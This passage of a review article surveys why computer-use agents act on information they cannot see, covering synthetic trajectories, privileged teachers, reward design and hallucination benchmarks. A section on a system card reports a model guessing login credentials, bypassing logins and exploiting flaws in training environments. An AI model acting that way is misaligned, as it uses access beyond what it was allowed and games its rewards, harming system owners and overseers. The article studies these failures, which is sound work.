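The count doesn't cover actions on real elements for imagined reasons, such as cancelling the wrong payment because the agent assumed it was for Prime. The trained agent also completed only 6.28% of WebArena tasks, though the untrained model completed none. An agent trained on 9,000 human steps from Mind2Web completed no WebArena tasks and did worse than one trained on 9,000 synthetic steps. Ou and colleagues attribute this partly to gaps in Mind2Web. For example, it has no tasks that end in a written answer, and its recordings don't show when to stop.

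*AutoGUIWorld* (2026) extends the idea from web code to images. An image generator draws the next screenshot from the current one, the planned action and the context of the run. The paper argues that realistic sequences of screenshots are enough to train an agent, because screenshots are all an agent ever sees. That is true if the generator gets the effects of hidden state right. For example, when an agent copies an address and pastes it five steps later, the generator has to draw the same address again, even though no clipboard stores it.

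### Instructions and reasons added afterwards

Other pipelines start with real recordings and write the instructions afterward. Yang, Song and colleagues (2025) built a test set of 5,318 tasks this way in *GUI-Robust*. Volunteers used websites and Windows programs as they normally would while software saved the screenshots and the position of each element they used. A model then described every step and condensed the steps into an instruction. The researchers told the model to stress the outcome of the final step, because it often captures what the person wanted.

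For ordinary tasks, ten annotators judged 72.57% of the Chinese instructions and 86.67% of the English ones to be accurate, and they corrected the others. Together they got through 100 tasks in 7.8 minutes, or about 47 seconds of one person's time per task. That may be enough time to notice that an instruction names the wrong product, but more time would not reveal a reason that was never on the screen.

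The model would probably write the instruction "Reject the travel claim" from a recording of the clerk. This instruction contains her decision, so the click makes sense without the email, but the task has changed from judging a claim to pressing a named button. If a user asked an agent trained on such data to "deal with the travel claims", it would have had no practice at finding out what the decision should be.

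Written reasoning raises a similar problem. *Mobile-Agent-v3.5* (2026) adds a thought to each step of trajectories that people or agents have already completed. For a task such as noting the weather in Paris and London in a memo, the software first extracts facts from the screen that later steps may need and stores them as memory. A model then writes a thought for each recorded action, using the memory, the observations and the progress so far. This is a sensible safeguard because a thought at step 9 can refer to a temperature from step 3 that is still in the agent's notes, but it can't supply facts that never appeared on the screen.

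Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Next Screenshot Knows*, give an example that shows how reasoning can get ahead of the screen. The task is to switch on Soft Wrap, a setting that fits long lines of text to the window. The option is inside a menu, and nothing on the screen shows which one until the menu opens. Suppose that it is under View and that a model has to explain the recorded click:

| Possible reasoning | What supports it before the click |
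|---|---|
| "I can see Soft Wrap in the View menu" | Nothing, because the menu is closed |
| "Soft Wrap is in the View menu, so I'll open it" | Knowledge of this particular app |
| "Soft Wrap changes how text looks, so I'll try View first" | The visible menu names and general knowledge |

All three lead to the right click, so a filter that checks only the action would keep them all. A checker that is also given the next screenshot, like OpenCUA's, might approve the first sentence, since Soft Wrap is visible once the menu has opened. A checker could catch this only if it received exactly what the agent had before the click and looked for support for each claim. The second sentence would still be difficult to judge, because the checker can't easily tell whether it reflects knowledge of the app or a guess.

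### Teachers that see more than the student

A teacher model can also have information the student lacks while it acts or corrects the student. For example, a teacher that reads a page's code may click a link below the visible part of the page. A student that trains on screenshots then learns from a click on a link it couldn't see. Li and colleagues instead give their teacher the next screenshot, and try to use this advantage without passing on bad habits.

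The student model receives the history and current screen, then generates reasoning and a proposed action. The teacher is the same model with the next screenshot added to its input. At each point in the student's response, the teacher computes probabilities for the next token, without generating a response of its own. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's for both the reasoning and the action.

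A gate keeps a response only if the student got the step wrong and the teacher's most probable tokens form the recorded action. For a click, the teacher's position must be within 20 units of the recorded one on a 1,000 by 1,000 grid. This removes cases where the next screenshot confused the teacher or didn't help it.

The method worked well on two sets of phone tasks:

| Training of the 8-billion-parameter model | AndroidWorld | AndroidLab |
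|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 59.05% | 39.13% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 61.35% | 37.43% |
| The same, with the teacher | 66.47% | 54.11% |

In a separate test with a smaller model, the gate and extra sampling raised the AndroidWorld score by 2.43 points when the teacher had no extra information. Showing the teacher the next screenshot added another 3.17 points. When the teacher saw the correct action instead, the larger model scored 58.62%, slightly below imitation alone. Li and colleagues suggest that a teacher with the answer can copy it, even when the recorded step was pointless.

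So privileged information can improve an agent. It helps in the Soft Wrap example because the option is in the same menu every time, and the student can memorise where it is and use that later without the teacher. The manager's decision about a trip is different for each claim, so the student has nothing to memorise.

The gate doesn't distinguish between these two cases. Suppose the clerk clicked Reject, the student clicks Approve at the other end of the form, and the next screenshot shows "Claim rejected". The teacher can work out the right click from that message, so the correction would pass the gate. The student would then learn to reject a claim when nothing on the form justified it, and perhaps to write a reason as well. Li and colleagues measured task completion, but not how often the student's reasoning described things it hadn't seen.

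### Replaying an instruction to find the gap

In *HATS*, Shao, Gao and colleagues (2026) test instructions written after the fact by having a model follow them. They concentrate on actions whose meaning depends on context. Two identical plus icons may do different things on different screens, some operations work only after an earlier step, and some buttons look alike but lead to different places. Random exploration of apps finds few such actions. Shao and colleagues report that over 70% of the traces it collects consist of obvious actions, such as opening a menu.

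HATS first explores an app and picks out a stretch of actions that seems to serve one purpose. A model writes an instruction for it, and the software returns to the same starting point and follows the instruction. It then calculates the share of the original actions that the replay reproduced:

R = original actions with a match in the replay / all original actions

If the original had five actions and the replay matched two, R is 0.4. If R is below 0.7, the model adds details missing from the instruction and the software tries again, up to a fixed number of rounds. Instructions that never pass don't enter the training data. In one example, the original run dealt with a particular day in a calendar, but the first instruction left out the date and the replay failed. The repaired version told the agent to go to October 26 and then click "Confirm".

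Low scores also guide the exploration. Each result receives a reward of 1 / (R + 0.01), so a replay with R = 0.4 receives about 2.4 and one with R = 0.9 about 1.1. The search therefore returns to the parts of an app where instructions are hardest to get right.

Shao and colleagues compared HATS with OS-Genesis, which explores at random and writes each instruction once. Both had a budget of 1,000 trajectories. On AndroidWorld, agents built on three models completed between 22.60% and 24.35% of tasks with HATS, and between 11.30% and 14.81% with OS-Genesis. On three WebArena sites, the ranges were 20.60% to 24.87% with HATS and 6.53% to 12.81% with OS-Genesis. The OS-Genesis web figures come from its original paper because Shao and colleagues could not reproduce them.

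These gains are good evidence that the choice and wording of training data matter, since the models and the number of trajectories stayed the same. They don't show how much of the benefit came from filling gaps in the instructions, because HATS also collects harder actions. A smaller test varied only the number of repair rounds. The average R rose from 0.26 with instructions written once to 0.40 after three rounds, and the share of tasks the agent completed rose from 16.00% to 23.07%. This fits the idea that missing details in instructions harm agents, but the test used only 20 tasks, and the first round of repairs made both figures slightly worse.

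Replay also can't detect a gap when the second run happens to guess correctly. If the instruction is to process a travel claim and the second run blindly clicks Approve, as the clerk did, R will be perfect.

### Mistakes that the training data lacks

Even accurate trajectories may not prepare an agent for its own mistakes. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,500 failed runs by 12 agents on OSWorld and looked for the action that started each failure. They compared these actions with the mistakes in the training sets AgentNet, AgentTrek and GUI-Reflection. GUI-Reflection adds artificial mistakes to existing recordings.

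Bu and colleagues found two gaps between the mistakes in the training sets and the mistakes agents made. The first was in the kind of mistake. The training sets mostly contained simple slips, such as clicking the wrong spot, or mistakes typical of people, while the agents more often misjudged their progress or made a bad plan. The size of this gap is hard to quantify because the researchers compared the kinds of mistake on a two-dimensional map. The second gap was in depth, the number of steps before anyone could recognise the mistake. Mistakes in the training data usually showed at once, but an agent might open last year's budget and edit it successfully for several steps before anything looked wrong.

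To measure the effect, Bu and colleagues built 1,216 test cases in which an agent takes over a run that has already gone wrong. The 32-billion-parameter OpenCUA model finished 37.2% of tasks when it took over one step after the mistake and 25.9% when five steps after. They think the longer history misleads the agent, which is close to the self-delusion in the prize-or-frog game.

One proposed remedy, RoTS, generates trajectories as a branching tree. On successful runs, it finds the points where the agent is most likely to make a mistake and starts new attempts there. On failed runs, it goes back to the mistake and has a model recover from it. This produced 800,000 training samples from 20,000 tasks, and 80,000 of those samples show an agent recognising or correcting a problem. A 32-billion-parameter agent trained on this data completed 41.8% of the test cases when it started one step after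 the mistake and 33.2% when it started five steps after.

The best evidence about cause comes from a test in which Bu and colleagues swapped the data while keeping the model and the number of samples fixed at 100,000. "Reflection" here means steps in which the person or agent notices and responds to a mistake:

| Training data | Noticed the mistake | Recovered and finished | OSWorld tasks completed |
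|---|---|---|---|
| AgentNet without reflection | 15.6% | 10.4% | 15.3% |
| AgentNet, one-tenth human reflection | 17.2% | 11.5% | 16.1% |
| AgentNet, one-tenth RoTS reflection | 26.6% | 19.5% | 18.8% |
| RoTS only | 32.1% | 22.1% | 21.4% |

The second and third rows differ in only a tenth of the samples, yet the agent noticed its mistakes much more often when it had trained on mistakes made by agents. This is strong evidence that training data can cause an agent to carry on as though nothing had gone wrong. The comparison doesn't test the effect of missing context, because the swap changed whose mistakes the agent saw, and probably the style of the written reasoning, but didn't remove an observation that explained an action. Raising the share of reflection to 30% lowered the OSWorld score to 14.8%, below the score with no reflection at all.

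RoTS also has a privileged teacher. Before a recovery attempt, one model compares the failed run with neighbouring attempts and writes advice for the model that will try again. The training samples contain the instruction, history, screen, reasoning and action, but not the advice. If another attempt had already found the missing file in the Downloads folder, the recovering model might go straight there, and the student would be trained on a run with no search. Bu and colleagues use other models to remove steps with poor plans or faulty actions, and these models' judgments match human judgments about 90% of the time. But this filter would keep the step that goes straight to Downloads, because its plan is good and its action is correct.

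### Training tasks that rewarded guessing passwords

Reinforcement learning can produce guessing even without a better-informed teacher. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes a clear case. Part of the model's reinforcement learning took place on simulated computers, and early in the run, staff who read the transcripts found that some tasks opened on a login page but didn't supply a username or password.

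The model could not complete such a task honestly without help. But it could try likely credentials, which sometimes worked and earned the reward. In more extreme cases, it bypassed the login entirely. Only a small fraction of the training tasks had this fault.

Anthropic then tested whether the habit had spread, using simulated computers that had not shown the problem in training. Its results cover several kinds of behaviour:

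| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Runs at a login page in which the model sought or guessed credentials | 100%, for every production Claude model |
| Runs in which Mythos 5.1 also tried more serious ways around the restrictions | About 20% |
| Mythos 5.1's rate of exploiting flaws in other unfamiliar computer tasks | About 15% |
| Computer-use environments that rewarded exploits or left openings for them | About half |

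Anthropic removed the environments in the last row from future training runs until it can improve them, and added new ones that discourage such behaviour. It had tested environments for exploits before using them, but with older models that weren't capable enough to find some of the flaws. It also hadn't rechecked old environments after improving its tests.

Anthropic concludes that the reward encouraged the guessing and that the habit generalised. The reward certainly favoured guessing in the faulty tasks, but it is harder to tell whether those tasks caused the guessing elsewhere, because every production model guessed every time. Older models may have trained on the same faulty environments, or they may have learned to guess from other data, such as text about common default passwords. With every model at 100%, the test also can't show whether the latest training run strengthened the habit.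 A copy of the model trained without the faulty tasks would settle this, but the system card doesn't report one.

The results also depend heavily on the situation. On a fixed set of environments also used to train earlier models, an automated check found credential misuse in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes for every model, and none for Mythos 5.1. Across all of Mythos 5.1's training, including newer environments, the figure was 0.43%, including attempts the model abandoned. That check flagged only clear-cut cases. The 100% figure for guessing applies only when a login page blocks the task and the model has no credentials.

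An agent that knows it has no password and tries a common one is guessing, usually without authorisation, rather than hallucinating. It would be hallucinating if it claimed that the user had supplied the password or acted as if it had permission. Guessing and hallucination can change independently, since Mythos 5.1 guessed as readily as earlier models but invented inputs less often.

### When a guess pays

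*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why ordinary scoring favours guesses. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so an answer with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than no answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examines work this way, including SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix software bugs.

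A penalty for mistakes changes this. Let p be the probability that the answer is right and λ the number of points that a wrong answer loses. Abstaining scores 0. The expected score for answering is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × λ

This is above zero when p > λ(1 − p), which rearranges to

p > λ / (1 + λ)

If test designers want the model to answer only when its confidence is above a threshold t, they can set λ = t / (1 − t), which makes the right-hand side equal t.

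In the expense form example, managers agree to 70% of trips, and "I need to check" counts as abstaining. With no penalty for wrong answers, approving blindly has an expected score of 0.7, so it beats abstaining. If the company wants at least 75% confidence, the penalty is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points (the paper prints 2 for this case, but its formula gives 3). Approving blindly then has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the agent does better to abstain.

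Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the instructions of mainstream tests, to make clear how much risk a model should take. They argue that a separate hallucination test would help less as long as most of the scores developers care about still reward guessing. They acknowledge that the ideal penalty would match the harm a mistake does in practice, which varies by use.

Training turns this arithmetic into a habit. GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method that Li and colleagues use, compares each attempt's reward with the average for all attempts at the same problem, then divides the difference by the standard deviation. Imagine eight attempts at a faulty login task. One guesses correctly and earns 1, six guess wrongly and earn 0, and one stops to ask the user and also earns 0. The average is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33:

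| Attempt | Reward | Training signal |
|---|---|---|
| The correct guess | 1 | (1 − 0.125) / 0.33 ≈ +2.6 |
| Each wrong guess | 0 | (0 − 0.125) / 0.33 ≈ −0.4 |
| Asking the user | 0 | (0 − 0.125) / 0.33 ≈ −0.4 |

Training makes the successful guess much more probable and asking slightly less probable. This happens without a demonstrator who knew the password or a recording that omitted it.

Kalai and colleagues also trace some errors to pretraining, when a model first learns from a large body of text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, they expect the model to be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays, even if every date in the text is correct. The model can't work out an unfamiliar person's birthday from a pattern, because there isn't one. An agent that states a plausible but false order number may therefore have acquired that tendency before it was trained on any trajectories.

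### Telling reward from imitation

This theory doesn't fully cover the clerk's email. Kalai and colleagues judge an answer using only the question and the answer itself. They leave cases of "hidden context", such as a user who asks about phones but means landlines, for later work. Imitating a better-informed expert is a hidden-context problem, because the expert's action was right for a reason missing from the model's input.

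The two causes lead to different behaviour on the expense form:

| | Imitating the clerk | Reward for correct decisions, with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy from the form alone | Approve 70% of the time, as she did | Approve every form |
| If the mailbox is within reach | Leave it closed, because she never opens it in the log | Open it, if exploration finds that this raises the score |
| If nobody can find the answer | Act as often as she did | Guess |
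| Direct remedy | Put the email, or the act of looking it up, in the record | Penalise wrong decisions and give credit for asking |

The second row shows that reinforcement learning doesn't always encourage guessing. Reading the email raises the expected score from 0.7 to 1, so a well-designed task would teach an agent to look. The login tasks encouraged guessing because the password wasn't available anywhere and asking for it earned nothing.

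Some training combines the two causes. Li and colleagues use reinforcement learning on recorded steps and reward the agent for how closely its action matches the recording. An action scores up to 0.5 each for its format, type and details, and the details score for a click falls only gradually with distance from the recorded click. Suppose the clerk clicked Reject and the Approve button is 100 units away. Under the reward formula, an agent that clicks Approve scores about 1.46 out of 1.5, which is enough to count as a success. An agent that asks the user a question instead, in the correct format, scores 0.5.

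## Failure analyses: how often agents act on things that are not there

If agents learn to guess from recordings or rewards, they should sometimes act on things that nothing in their input supports. Since 2025, several research teams have measured how often this happens, and their rates range from about one in eight to more than half. The rates differ mainly because the teams counted different things and often chose situations where mistakes were likely.

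### A password sent to the wrong person

*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to message several employees about their passwords. After writing to Mike Chen, it needed to click a button and then type Mark Johnson's name to open a chat with him. The agent merged the two actions into one malformed click, which left Mike's chat open. The next observation showed this, but the agent assumed it had switched chats and sent Mark's password to Mike.

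The malformed click was an ordinary wrong action, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to poor knowledge of web interfaces. The message was a hallucinated action. Missing information can't explain it, because the page showed whose chat was open. It looks like self-delusion, with the agent treating its own click as proof that the chat had changed.

Zhang and colleagues sort hallucinated actions by what they contradict. An action can be unfaithful to the instructions (acting on a wish the user never expressed), to the history (repeating a finished step), or to the observation (clicking a button that isn't there). They count an action as hallucinated only if it is also wrong, so an agent that approved an expense claim without seeing it would not count if the manager happened to agree.

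These errors are hard to study because an agent may take a different path each time it runs. Zhang and colleagues therefore froze the agent just before a likely error. They ran agents in six test environments and discarded failures with other causes, such as unfamiliar software. They then looked for steps where a known trigger was present and the agent's input contained enough evidence for a sound decision. For each step, they saved the instruction, history and observation so that they could give any model the same input and ask for the next action.

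OpenAI's o4-mini created more cases by rewriting part of the observation, such as a colleague's question. It also judged the models' actions and reasoning. The table shows how often three of the models hallucinated in each of the six risk settings, one of which has two parts:

| Risk setting | Example | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question outside the task | A colleague asks for a fact the agent was never given | 37.1% | 32.3% | 49.6% |
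| Unexpected result | The chat does not change after a click | 20.5% | 38.5% | 55.1% |
| Impossible goal | The user wants to fill in a field that doesn't exist | 45.7% | 59.3% | 55.7% |
| Faulty instruction | A detail in the task turns out to be misleading | 20.3% | 34.8% | 49.3% |
| Flawed history: repetition | The agent has been repeating the same action | 32.5% | 34.5% | 35.1% |
| Flawed history: errors | An error message followed an earlier action | 18.5% | 31.1% | 37.7% |
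| Pop-up | A survey appears on the page | 15.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Overall | | 29.0% | 33.9% | 41.6% |

These rates come from steps chosen because they were risky, so they don't mean that Claude 3.7 Sonnet hallucinated in 29% of all its actions. The judge, o4-mini, also made mistakes. It agreed with human annotators on 76% of a sample of 160 cases. Each test also ends after one action, so an agent can't notice its mistake on the next screen.

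Questions outside the task are the closest match to the clerk's missing email. In one case, the agent asks a colleague, Huang Jie, for the list of participants in a company meeting. Huang Jie asks which department organised it, but the agent's input doesn't include that information. DeepSeek's chat model answered that it was the Engineering department. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified that the information was missing and asked the user.

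An employee recorded doing this task would probably have known who organised the meeting and answered at once. A model trained on many such recordings could learn to answer without learning to check whether it knows. Zhang and colleagues suspect instead that models learn from chat training to fill gaps in a conversation with something plausible, and carry the habit into work where it does harm. They tested neither explanation.

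All three models did worst on impossible goals. This may be partly because training sets made from successful runs contain few examples of an agent reporting that a task can't be done. Rewarding agents for finishing tasks would have much the same effect.

### Newer models

All the models in that table are from 2025 or earlier. *Are We There Yet?* (2026) tested computer-using agents on desktop programs, with blind users in mind. Of GPT-5's 597 failed attempts, 147 (24.6%) involved actions that the current screen did not support. Across all models, the figure was 22.6% of 3,489 failures. The count includes clicks that missed a real control as well as actions on invented ones.

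In one case, a user wanted to password-protect a document, and the model placed the "Protect Document" command under the Home tab instead of Review. Word shows the commands for only one tab at a time, so the agent had the same problem as the agent that searched the menus for Soft Wrap.

*Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026) tested eight models on 750 tasks that required gathering evidence on websites and then making a decision. In 12.6% of the runs, the agent supported its decision with invented facts. Agents often reached the right part of the site but failed to extract the evidence that mattered. Larger models, newer models and models that reason before answering still had the problem.

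Neither figure shows whether agents have improved since MIRAGE-Bench, because the tests are so different. *HalluHard* (2026) compares successive models on the same questions, although it measures false statements in long conversations rather than actions. With extended thinking, the rate of false statements was 64.8% for GPT-5 and 53.8% for GPT-5.2. Web search lowered the newer model's rate to 38.2%, so search seems to reduce them, but not always. Claude Opus 4.5's rate on the coding questions rose from 25.7% to 29.0% with search.

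OpenAI has since replaced both GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, and rates for current agents may well be lower. Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.1 invents inputs less often than earlier models is consistent with this.

### Finding the step where a run went wrong

Testing an agent at a frozen step is useful for a known danger, but in a full run an error may begin long before it becomes visible. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covers 693 trajectories, averaging 7.6 steps, from seven agent systems that answered questions or carried out sequences of tool calls. In 443 of them, the agent ended with a plausible but wrong result, which Liu and colleagues count as a hallucination.

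The 64% figure comes from a filtered set of runs, so it is not a general failure rate. Liu and colleagues left out runs that ended without an answer and runs with only one or two valid steps. They also dropped every run on which four AI judges fully agreed, which removed the easy cases.

For each hallucinated run, they wanted to identify the earliest step whose correction would have been enough to make the result right:

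t* = min { t : y(τ) ≠ y′ and y(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = y′ }

Here τ is the run, y(τ) is its result, y′ is the correct result, and τ⁽ᵗ⁾ is the run as it would have continued with step t corrected. Suppose an agent mixes up three regions in its plan and later runs a program that correctly adds up the figures for the wrong regions. The plan is the responsible step, even though the program produces the final number.

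Even people found this difficult. Before discussing their answers, annotators agreed on whether a run was hallucinated 98.9% of the time, but on the responsible step only 77.9% of the time. AI models did much worse:

| Test | Responsible step found |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 8.7% |
| GPT-5, shown the whole run at once | 32.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, shown the whole run at once | 41.1% |
| GPT-5, shown one step at a time | 42.7% |
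| Average of five proprietary models, tool-use errors only | 11.6% |

Showing GPT-5 one step at a time more than tripled the number of tokens. Errors in tool use, such as calling the wrong tool or giving it a wrong value, were the hardest to trace. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on them, at 19.4%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the judge has to keep track of how each call changed the environment, which is harder than spotting a false sentence. Three models found the step with the error in an average of 29.9% of runs with up to five steps, but in only 11.4% of runs with 11 or more.

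These results matter for training because developers often use AI models to filter trajectories. A filter built on these models would leave many of the responsible steps in the data, especially in long runs that use tools.

The annotators had the correct answer and worked solutions that AI models had written using that answer. This let them find errors the agent missed, but they may also have blamed the agent for lacking a fact it could not have found. One category even covers false information that came from the user.

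### Judging an agent by what it could see

Jin and colleagues avoid this problem by defining a hallucination relative to the agent's information state, s̃. An action a is hallucinated if it meets both of these conditions:

π(a | s̃) > π(a* | s̃)

Q(s̃, a*) − Q(s̃, a) > δ

π(a | s̃) is the probability that the agent gives to action a. Q(s̃, a) is the total reward it can expect if it takes that action and then does as well as possible with the information it has. The best action by this measure is a*, and δ is a tolerance for small mistakes. In words, the agent prefers an action that is clearly worse than the best one open to it.

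On the expense form, suppose that a correct decision earns 1 point, a wrong one earns nothing, and δ is 0.2. Managers agree to 70% of trips:

| Action the agent prefers | If it has no way to check | If it can open the mailbox |
|---|---|---|
| Open the mailbox first | Not possible | Expects 1 point: the best action |
| Approve | Expects 0.7: the best action | Expects 0.7: hallucinated |
| Reject | Expects 0.3: hallucinated | Expects 0.3: hallucinated |

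When the agent can't check whether the manager refused a form, approving it is the best choice available and doesn't count as a hallucination, even if the manager did refuse it. Rejecting the form would be a hallucination, even though the clerk rejected it for a good reason.

If a benchmark treats recorded actions as correct, an agent that cannot see the email can score on the 30% of forms that the clerk rejected only by preferring an action that Jin and colleagues would call hallucinated. A perfect score would therefore suggest that the answers had leaked, and a low score might not mean that the agent chose badly.

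Recorded actions can also be too narrow a standard, even when nothing is missing from the screen. Jin and colleagues found that agents were marked wrong for using the phone's back command when the recorded person had tapped a back arrow, for picking a search suggestion when the person had typed the whole query, and for tapping an icon when the person had tapped the label beside it. They kept such cases in their test for AI judges so that a judge couldn't pass by only comparing the agent's action with the recorded one.

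The definition has weaknesses. It depends on the reward, so in a test that gives no credit for asking a question, blind approval becomes the best action and no longer counts as a hallucination. It also ignores what the agent believes. If approving the form is the best choice, an agent could approve it and invent the manager's agreement as its reason, and the action still would not count as a hallucination. Conversely, a badly chosen action can meet both conditions and count as one even if the agent invented nothing.

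Nobody can calculate the best policy for a real phone or computer, so Jin and colleagues use human experts as a stand-in, who must see only what the agent saw.

### Eight kinds of error

In practice, Jin and colleagues classify errors by type. They studied agents' failures on the phone datasets AndroidControl and GUI-Odyssey and grouped them into four errors of perception and four of reasoning:

| Type | Example |
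|---|---|
| Screen state | Starting work while the page is still loading |
| Element existence | Clicking a back arrow in an empty corner of the screen |
| Element attribute | Tapping a slider that needs to be dragged |
| Element relation | Choosing the wrong slot in a calendar grid |
| Instruction | Opening the settings when told to click the first slide |
| Context | Typing different text from the text supplied |
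| Logic | Going back to find meeting details, with no reason to expect them there |
| Fact | Choosing Parinacota, a hamlet in Chile, when asked for the weather in Paris |

Only the element-existence category specifically covers things that aren't there. If an agent overlooks a button that is there, Jin and colleagues call this an attribute error, since the agent probably saw the button but misunderstood its purpose.

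One of the cases does involve missing context. An agent copied a web address and later had to enter it somewhere else. The summary of its history didn't include the address, and instead of pasting it, the agent typed a made-up one assembled from text on the current screen. A harness that kept the copied text in the history would probably have prevented this error, although the agent wouldn't have needed the text if it had used the paste command.

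Jin and colleagues measured how common these errors are by having AI models judge three small agents' answers to questions that often produced mistakes. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, chose an accepted label in 81.4% of the cases that the researchers had labelled themselves. It found hallucinations in 57.5% of answers from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 54.5% from GUI-Owl-7B and 41.3% from UI-TARS-1.5-7B. GUI-Owl's rate depended heavily on the judge and was 39.0% when Seed-1.8 judged the answers.

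The judges also received the recorded action as a guide. Their prompt included a warning that this action was not the absolute truth, but it could still have influenced their verdicts. If the person who made the recording knew something that wasn't on the screen, the recorded action gave the judges a hint about it, which the agent didn't have.

### Training on 9,000 examples

Jin and colleagues then tried to reduce these rates with a small amount of further training, using 3,000 examples for imitation and 6,000 for reinforcement learning. The examples came from AndroidControl, GUI-Odyssey and ShowUI, a dataset for locating things on a screen. For the imitation examples, a larger model wrote structured reasoning that described the screen, related it to the task and the history, and then chose an action. The agent also had to check afterwards that the action matched its reasoning.

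They tested the parts of this method separately. The figures are hallucination rates according to Gemini 3 Flash:

| Training | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GUI-Owl-7B | UI-TARS-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 54.5% | 41.3% |
| Imitation without structured reasoning | 39.2% | 34.0% | 35.8% |
| The same, with reinforcement learning | 35.8% | 30.9% | 30.0% |
| Imitation with structured reasoning | 29.3% | 26.9% | 29.1% |
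| The same, with reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 21.3% | 21.7% |

Structured reasoning helped all three agents, with or without reinforcement learning. This is decent evidence that the content of the training examples affects how often agents hallucinate, because the agents in the second and fourth rows start from the same models. Structured reasoning probably helps because an agent that has to describe the screen before acting is less likely to ignore it.

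The size of the drop from the untrained agents' rate is less certain. If the researchers chose the questions because these agents had failed on them, almost any change to the agents would have lowered the rate. The error types also came from two of the datasets that supplied training examples, so the agents may partly have learned those datasets' conventions.

Jin and colleagues' reward for reinforcement learning also conflicts with their definition. It gives no credit for an action whose type differs from the recorded one. If the person had used the back command, an agent that tapped a back arrow would get no credit, although the researchers' labelling rules count both as correct. On the clerk's log, the same reward would encourage the agent to reject forms for reasons it couldn't see.

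### Icons that are not on the screen

Asking a model to locate an element that isn't on the screen also tests whether it invents one. Zhang, Jing and colleagues, in *Evaluating and Easing Hallucinations for GUI Grounding*, built a benchmark of 2,000 cases, half in English and half in Chinese. In about 60% of them, the requested element is absent, such as a PowerPoint icon on a desktop without one, and the model should reply that it isn't there. The other cases test whether the model confuses similar icons, such as those for tennis and table tennis.

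On the English screens, five general-purpose models correctly refused 64% to 72% of requests for absent elements. Seven of the nine models specialised for screen work refused only 25% to 44% of them. The other two, GUI-Actor and GUI-Owl, refused 62.5%.

This pattern could come from training data. Examples that teach a model to locate things usually ask for something that is on the screen, so the model can learn to answer every request with a position. Recordings with frames taken too early, as in the invoice example, could strengthen the habit.

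However, the test prompt requires the model to output only coordinates, so a model that follows it exactly cannot refuse. Some of the specialised models may therefore follow the format more strictly, or be less able to answer in any other way, rather than be more prone to hallucinating icons. A prompt that allowed "not found" as an answer would separate these explanations.

Zhang, Jing and colleagues also retrained two general models on data that included 10,000 screens with examples of confusing or absent elements. The rate of correct refusals on English screens rose from 67.8% to 74.3% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 64.0% to 67.9% for InternVL3.5-8B. The training data also contained about 1.2 million examples from public datasets and 20,000 screens with every element labelled. No model was trained with only the absent-element examples removed, so the gain can't be attributed to them alone.

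### Choosing actions that are not on the list

In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test that needs no judge. They ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small general-purpose language model, on live websites from Online-Mind2Web. At each step, a program gave the model a summary of the page and a list of possible actions. The prompt included an instruction, in capital letters, to choose only from the list. They counted any other action as a hallucination.

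Of the 2,071 actions in 300 runs, 32.6% were not on the list. In one run, the model had to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the website of CarMax, a car dealer. It tried to type into a search box that wasn't on the list, when it could have clicked the "Shop" link at the top of the page. The most common invented elements had names like "Search", "Explore" and "Find", which described the model's planned next step.

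The count may include a few errors in which the model broke a clear instruction but did not invent an element. Some list entries identify an element by a long string of code, which the model could have miscopied after making a sensible choice. The program that built the list might also have missed a search box that was really there.

To look for the cause, Aghzal and colleagues then trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input, to predict whether the next action would be missing from the list. At the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, the probe reached an AUC of 0.80. This means it would score a randomly chosen hallucinated step higher than a randomly chosen valid one 80% of the time.

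The model therefore often seems likely to produce an invented action even before it starts to write. The probe may be detecting pages where nothing on the list fits the model's planned action, or some other feature of difficult steps, so its result doesn't show that the model represents the element as missing.

The researchers trained another probe at the point where the model begins to name the element, and used it for steering, which means adjusting the internal activity in the direction the probe had found. This moved 85% of the hallucinated actions back onto the list but pushed 7% of the valid ones off it. If those rates held for all 2,071 actions, the share of hallucinations would fall from 32.6% to about 10%:

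0.326 × 0.15 + 0.674 × 0.07 ≈ 0.096

An action on the list isn't necessarily useful, so the agent might still fail its tasks. Steering also lost much of its effect when Aghzal and colleagues presented the same actions as a numbered list instead of in JSON. The probe had evidently learned something about the format as well as about hallucination.

### Could earlier training be the cause?

The list was in the prompt, so missing input can't explain these errors. But training could have taught the model to rely too little on such lists, for example if it had to name elements missing from shortened pages like Mind2Web's.

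Alibaba, which developed the model, hasn't published the training data, so nobody outside the company can check whether the data included anything like this. A simpler explanation is that most large shopping sites have a search box, so a model trained on a lot of text about websites will predict one, even if every trajectory it trained on was complete.

Aghzal and colleagues translated the activity of the model's later layers into words, and the results fit that explanation. In hallucinated steps, the words converged on general labels such as "Search" or "Find", often after the Chinese word for "search" had appeared. The model seems to have represented the next step in general terms before tying it to the page. Knowledge of typical websites would have the most influence at that point, but a habit learned from incomplete recordings might produce the same pattern.

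In another test, the researchers took the valid action the model had chosen off the list and reran the step. The model then produced an off-list action in 38% of cases. In the other 62%, it chose another action from the list, so it was not simply ignoring the list.

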